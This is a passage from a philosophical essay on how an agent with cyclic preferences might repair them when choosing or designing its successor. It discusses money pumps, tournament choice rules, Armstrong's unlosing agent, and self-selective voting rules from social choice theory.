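The earlier defence of taking a beaten option relied on every option on the menu being beaten. It fails when only A-minus and B are left, because nothing available beats A-minus. An agent that takes B anyway needs a defence in which an option it can no longer have still counts against one that it can. Rabinowicz takes a middle position, on which an agent that resolutely sticks to its plans can't be exploited, but rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute because it applies to each action separately. This lets an agent be resolute if it wants to, although Gustafsson would still say that it acts irrationally when it takes B.

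The economist Peter Hammond would reject the whole search for a rule. Hammond's consequentialism requires that the outcomes an agent might reach depend only on which outcomes are available, never on the order of the steps. In Ahmed's notation,

$$C^*(T) = C(T^*) \quad \text{for every tree } T.$$

The agent must be able to reach every option it accepts and no option it rejects. No agent with cyclic preferences can meet this requirement. Suppose it accepts A from A, B and C. In a tree where it first decides whether to take B, and chooses between A and C if it doesn't, it can never end up with A, because it takes C from that pair. Similar trees rule out accepting B or C.

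Ahmed's reply to Hammond is convincing. A committee has three suitable candidates and wants only to appoint one of them. The personnel department insists on eliminating candidates in two stages, so the committee always starts by dropping whoever comes last in the alphabet. That candidate never gets the job, which may be unfair, but the committee still gets what it wanted. An agent that accepts A, B and C and always ends up with C is in the same position.

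So Hammond's condition gives the agent no reason to abandon its cycle, but Ahmed's test gives some reason to an agent that rejects waste. How strong that reason is depends partly on whether the agent will ever face such a tree. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But an agent that cares about outcomes has reason to ask how likely it is to face one and how much it would lose. It can also avoid some of these trees. If it can list all its designs before it commits to any platform, and choose from the whole list at once, it can follow the uncovered set without wasting anything.

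## Would the agent choose a successor that keeps the same rule?

Sometimes it would. If the agent expects only one more choice between two outcomes, it does best to leave itself unchanged, keeping the cycle. If it expects many related choices, it has good reason to remove the cycle, but its preferences don't determine how to remove it. If it can also replace its choice rule, some rules would lead it to switch to a different one.

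### The cycle among the repairs

A, B and C are repaired versions of the agent with transitive preferences, and each would be content to stay as it is. But the agent's own preferences among them form the same cycle as before, so the top cycle, the uncovered set and its refinements permit all three repairs.

The other three ways to rank the outcomes are worse. For example, a design that ranks them a, c, b brings about a, just as A does, but keeps only one of the agent's three preferences. If a turned out to be impossible, A would bring about b and this design would bring about c, and the agent prefers b to c. The rankings b, a, c and c, b, a are worse than B and C, respectively, for the same reasons.

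### When some preferences are stronger

Suppose the agent gives speed a weight of 0.40, reliability 0.35 and cost 0.25. It still has the same cycle, but its preferences now differ in strength:

| Preference | Criteria in favour | Weight in favour |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | speed, cost | 0.65 |
| b over c | speed, reliability | 0.75 |
| c over a | reliability, cost | 0.60 |

If the agent drops the weakest preference, c over a, it is left with the ranking a, b, c and should become A. The split cycle rule now also accepts only A from the menu of six.

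The weakest preference in this cycle is always the one the heaviest criterion opposes, so dropping it means adopting that criterion's ranking. Even with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the agent would become A and rank these outcomes by speed alone, which is a big change to base on a difference of 0.01.

The agent could also give two points for first place on a criterion and one for second, and multiply them by the weights. Then a scores 1.05, b scores 1.10 and c scores 0.85, so the agent should become B. So even an agent that knows how strong its preferences are must decide how to use that information.

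These preference strengths can't be differences in utility, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. An agent whose preference strengths are differences in utility therefore has no cycle to repair.

### What if the agent stays as it is?

Let U be the unmodified agent, and suppose that becoming A, B or C uses up a small amount of some resource that staying unchanged would save. If a, b and c will all still be available later, the value of U depends on which one U will take.

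| U would take | U beats | U loses to | Uncovered set of U, A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A, B | C | U, B, C |
| b | B, C | A | U, A, C |
| c | C, A | B | U, A, B |

In each case, U replaces the design that would bring about the same outcome. An agent that would take a anyway gains nothing by first turning itself into A. The top cycle always keeps all four options, for the same reason it keeps wasteful copies.

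Suppose U would pick a, b or c at random with equal chances. The agent's preferences between outcomes don't cover lotteries, so we need a further assumption, such as that it prefers whichever option is more likely to turn out better. U then beats A two times in three. It does better if it draws c, and also if it draws a, because it has saved the cost of rewriting. The same is true against B and C, so U is maximal and the agent should stay as it is. But if staying costs slightly more than rewriting, perhaps because the agent will have to deliberate again, U loses to each design two times in three. If the costs are equal, U ties with all three, and both the top cycle and the Schwartz set contain all four options.

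The agent may be unable to predict its later choice or even assign probabilities to it. It then can't compare U with some of the designs, so the rules that need a winner or a tie for every pair don't apply.

Waiting can also make the agent's choice depend solely on how many days remain before a deadline when it starts. Suppose it can modify itself on any day before the deadline and does so whenever some design beats the outcome of waiting. If it would take a at the deadline, then one day earlier it becomes C, because only c beats a. Two days before the deadline, it knows that waiting would lead to c, so it becomes B. Three days before, it becomes A, and the pattern repeats.

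The case for keeping the same rule is much stronger if the agent will later make a single choice between two of the outcomes and doesn't yet know which two. U and A make the same choice between a and b, and between b and c. Between a and c, U chooses c, which the agent prefers, while A chooses a. So, ignoring any disadvantage of rewriting itself, U never does worse than A and sometimes does better. The same is true of U compared with B and with C, because every repair gives up a preference that the agent might still want to act on.

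This reverses if someone can exploit U with the Upfront Money Pump and make it waste more than the rewriting would cost. U then ends up with a worse version of a, and A covers U. The agent should therefore modify itself, but it still has to choose among A, B and C.

### Armstrong's unlosing agent

An expected utility maximiser takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong calls it almost a theorem that such an agent stays stable when it modifies itself or builds successors. The exceptions include social pressure to change and other agents that care about its inner workings. Agents that don't maximise expected utility are under pressure to become equivalent to ones that do, so Armstrong suggests asking of an unstable agent "what kind of stable design would that agent converge to?" He also asks whether the stable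 design would keep the properties we wanted from the unstable one, and whether we could build the stable design directly.

His first findings suggest that satisficers, which look for an option that is good enough, could converge to very different kinds of behaviour. They also suggest that an agent that roughly maximises the expected value of some utility function might converge to one that maximises a different function.

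Armstrong's "unlosing" agent is the one that departs from its preferences whenever its record of past decisions shows a loss coming. Suppose it has taken a over b and b over c. If it now has to choose between a and c, taking c would complete the cycle, so it takes a instead. From then on it behaves like A. The order of the choices determines which repair it makes:

| Last pair to come up | Preference it gives up | Behaves like |
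|---|---|---|
| a and c | c over a | A |
| a and b | a over b | B |
| b and c | b over c | C |

The agent's preferences treat the three repairs alike, so something else has to decide between them, even if the choice may seem arbitrary. The unlosing agent also gives up a preference only when it has to. If the third pair never comes up, it can follow all its preferences.

A record of the past doesn't prevent every loss, though. Suppose the agent receives a plan for a, b or c at random, and can then twice pay a fee to swap its plan for the one it prefers. If it starts with a, it pays for c and then for b. If it starts with b, it ends with c, and if it starts with c, it ends with a. It never returns to the plan it started with, so its record shows no cycle. But each outcome still has a probability of one third, and the agent has paid two fees for nothing. To avoid this, it would have to consider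 the swaps it will make later as well as those it has already made.

The unlosing agent also faces the objection that *Money-Pump Arguments* makes to sticking to a plan, because it chooses a over c even though it still prefers c. It could avoid the objection by actually changing its preferences at that point, but then it would have become A.

Real agents can't keep and consult an unlimited record. Armstrong suggests that such an agent might simplify its record into a utility function once it gets too long. If the agent does this after recording only a over b, the rankings of A and C fit the record, but B's doesn't. The agent prefers C to A, so it should become C. A single past decision can therefore break the cycle if the agent treats it as binding.

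Armstrong thinks the stable preferences an agent reaches will depend on its limits of memory, computing power and foresight, and on its preferences about how to change. His second question is awkward for the agent with three criteria because it wanted a successor that weighs speed, reliability and cost, but each repair ranks the outcomes by only one of them.

### Repairs guided by what is better

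The agent might hope to base its repair on something better than the order of past events. Nissan-Rozen (2010), in *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?*, considers an agent that accepts transitivity but notices that its own preferences violate it. The agent believes that some options are better than others regardless of what it prefers, so it seems reasonable for these beliefs to influence which preferences it changes. Nissan-Rozen proves that if this influence meets two natural conditions and there are infinitely many options, the agent must end up indifferent between all but two of them.

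That repair would remove the cycle and almost everything else the agent cared about. The result doesn't apply to a menu of six, and an agent that compares designs by speed, reliability and cost need not believe that anything is better independently of its preferences. But a successor may have to rank far more outcomes than the menu has designs. If those outcomes are unlimited, an agent that does have such beliefs can't ignore the result just because its menu is short.

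### Rules that choose themselves

Economists have similarly asked whether a society that used its voting rule to choose a voting rule would keep the one it has. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, calls a rule self-selective if it would choose itself from a menu that includes rival rules. Voters rank the rules by the outcomes those rules would produce, and are indifferent between rules that would produce the same outcome. A rule counts as self-selective if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking these ties.

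*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), of which Hermida-Rivera is an author, shows how a voting rule can fail to choose itself. Three voters rank four options in the order x, y, z, w, and two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality, which counts first places, chooses x. The Borda rule, which adds up points for ranks, chooses y. Three of the five voters prefer x to y, so they prefer plurality to Borda. Borda follows the majority when there are only two options, so when the options are these two rules, it chooses plurality over itself. With different voters, plurality can likewise choose Borda.

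Koray's theorem concerns voting rules that always choose exactly one option, ignore the options' names, and choose an option if every voter ranks it first. Such a rule chooses itself from every finite menu of rules that ignore names, whatever the voters' rankings, if and only if it is a dictatorship, which always chooses the same voter's top option. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the same is true when the rule only has to choose itself over one rival at a time.

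In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko (2006) object that this test includes ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They show that some rules other than dictatorships pass if the society excludes inefficient rivals, meaning rules that sometimes choose an option when everyone prefers another. They also give an example in which four familiar voting rules choose four different options and each rule chooses itself, so passing the test for one set of rankings doesn't single out a rule.

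If the agent's three criteria take the place of voters, the dictatorships are the rules that follow only speed, only reliability or only cost. On the outcomes a, b and c, these rules are the repaired designs A, B and C. Each would choose to stay as it is, so Koray's test doesn't help the agent choose among them either.

The theorem matters largely because voters have interests that a dictator can ignore. Reliability and cost have no interests, so the agent wrongs nobody by ignoring them, although it may lose something it values. If the agent is the only voter, dictatorship just means choosing its favourite option. That would be harmless, but the theorem assumes that each voter has a transitive ranking, and this agent has no favourite.

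### Would the tournament rules choose themselves?

Koray's theorem doesn't cover the tournament rules directly, because they can accept several options. But the agent can apply a similar test if it picks at random from each rule's choice set and again prefers whichever option is more likely to turn out better.

On the menu of six successors, the uncovered set keeps three and the top cycle keeps five. Of the fifteen equally likely pairs of picks, the uncovered set's pick beats the top cycle's in seven, loses in five and ties in three. An agent that used the top cycle to choose between these two rules would therefore adopt the uncovered set. On the menu of 303 successors, the uncovered set's pick wins about 99% of the time.

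The uncovered set has the same problem on the menu of P to T. It allows P, Q, R or S, while the minimal covering set allows only P, Q or S. Of the twelve possible pairs of picks, the minimal covering set's pick wins five, loses four and ties three. So an agent that used the uncovered set here would replace it with the minimal covering set.

No rule can beat the bipartisan lottery in this way, because no single option can, and every other rule produces either one option or a lottery over several. An agent that uses the bipartisan lottery therefore never has a reason of this kind to replace it. This is only a modest point in the lottery's favor, because the test compares rules by the same standard that defines the lottery. An agent that compared lotteries differently might reach a different conclusion.

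### A separate rule for changing the rules

Requiring a rule to survive every challenge is weaker than requiring it to select itself from a menu. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000; journal version 2004) studies the weaker requirement for societies that make yes-or-no decisions. A rule is the number of votes $s$ needed to approve a change. Each voter $i$ expects to favour change in a future vote with probability $p_i$, and wants to maximise the chance of being on the winning side. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than $s$ voters prefer the alternative.

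Sometimes no rule is self-stable. In one example, five voters favour change with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. If a change needs three votes, the first three voters lower the requirement to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it to three again. The society can keep switching between these two rules even though no voter has cyclic preferences.

Barbera and Jackson solve this by using one rule for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. They prove that a constitution with majority rule for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. An easier rule for amendments can undermine the ordinary rule. In California, school bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

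Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) also allows rules that give voters different powers. If voters who are indifferent between two rules keep the current one, a two-out-of-three majority is stable whatever beliefs the voters share about future decisions. A rival rule needs two votes to win, but it can't make any two voters both better off, because majority rule already follows them when they agree and any rule satisfies exactly one of them when they disagree. If indifferent voters may also vote for change, even majority rule can be replaced. In that case, Gafni shows that only a dictatorship is sure to survive when each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others.

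The argument for two-out-of-three majority fails here because the agent has three outcomes to choose from. If U would take a, c is better on both reliability and cost, but U doesn't choose it. The same problem arises if U would take b or c. Gafni also considers voters who reject a change they like because it would lead to another that they don't. That kind of foresight wouldn't prevent C from replacing U, because C wouldn't want to change again.

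A version of Barbera and Jackson's solution does carry over. The agent could make ordinary choices by majority among its criteria, but modify itself only if all three criteria favour the change. Under this rule, if U would take a, it would refuse to become C, which is worse on speed. If U would end up with a wasteful version of a, it could still become A. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle, so the agent could never modify itself in a circle. But the rule protects whichever design is already in place. An agent that started as A or C would keep that design only because it was there first. Barbera and Jackson claim only that stable constitutions are the ones likely to last, not that they are better than others.
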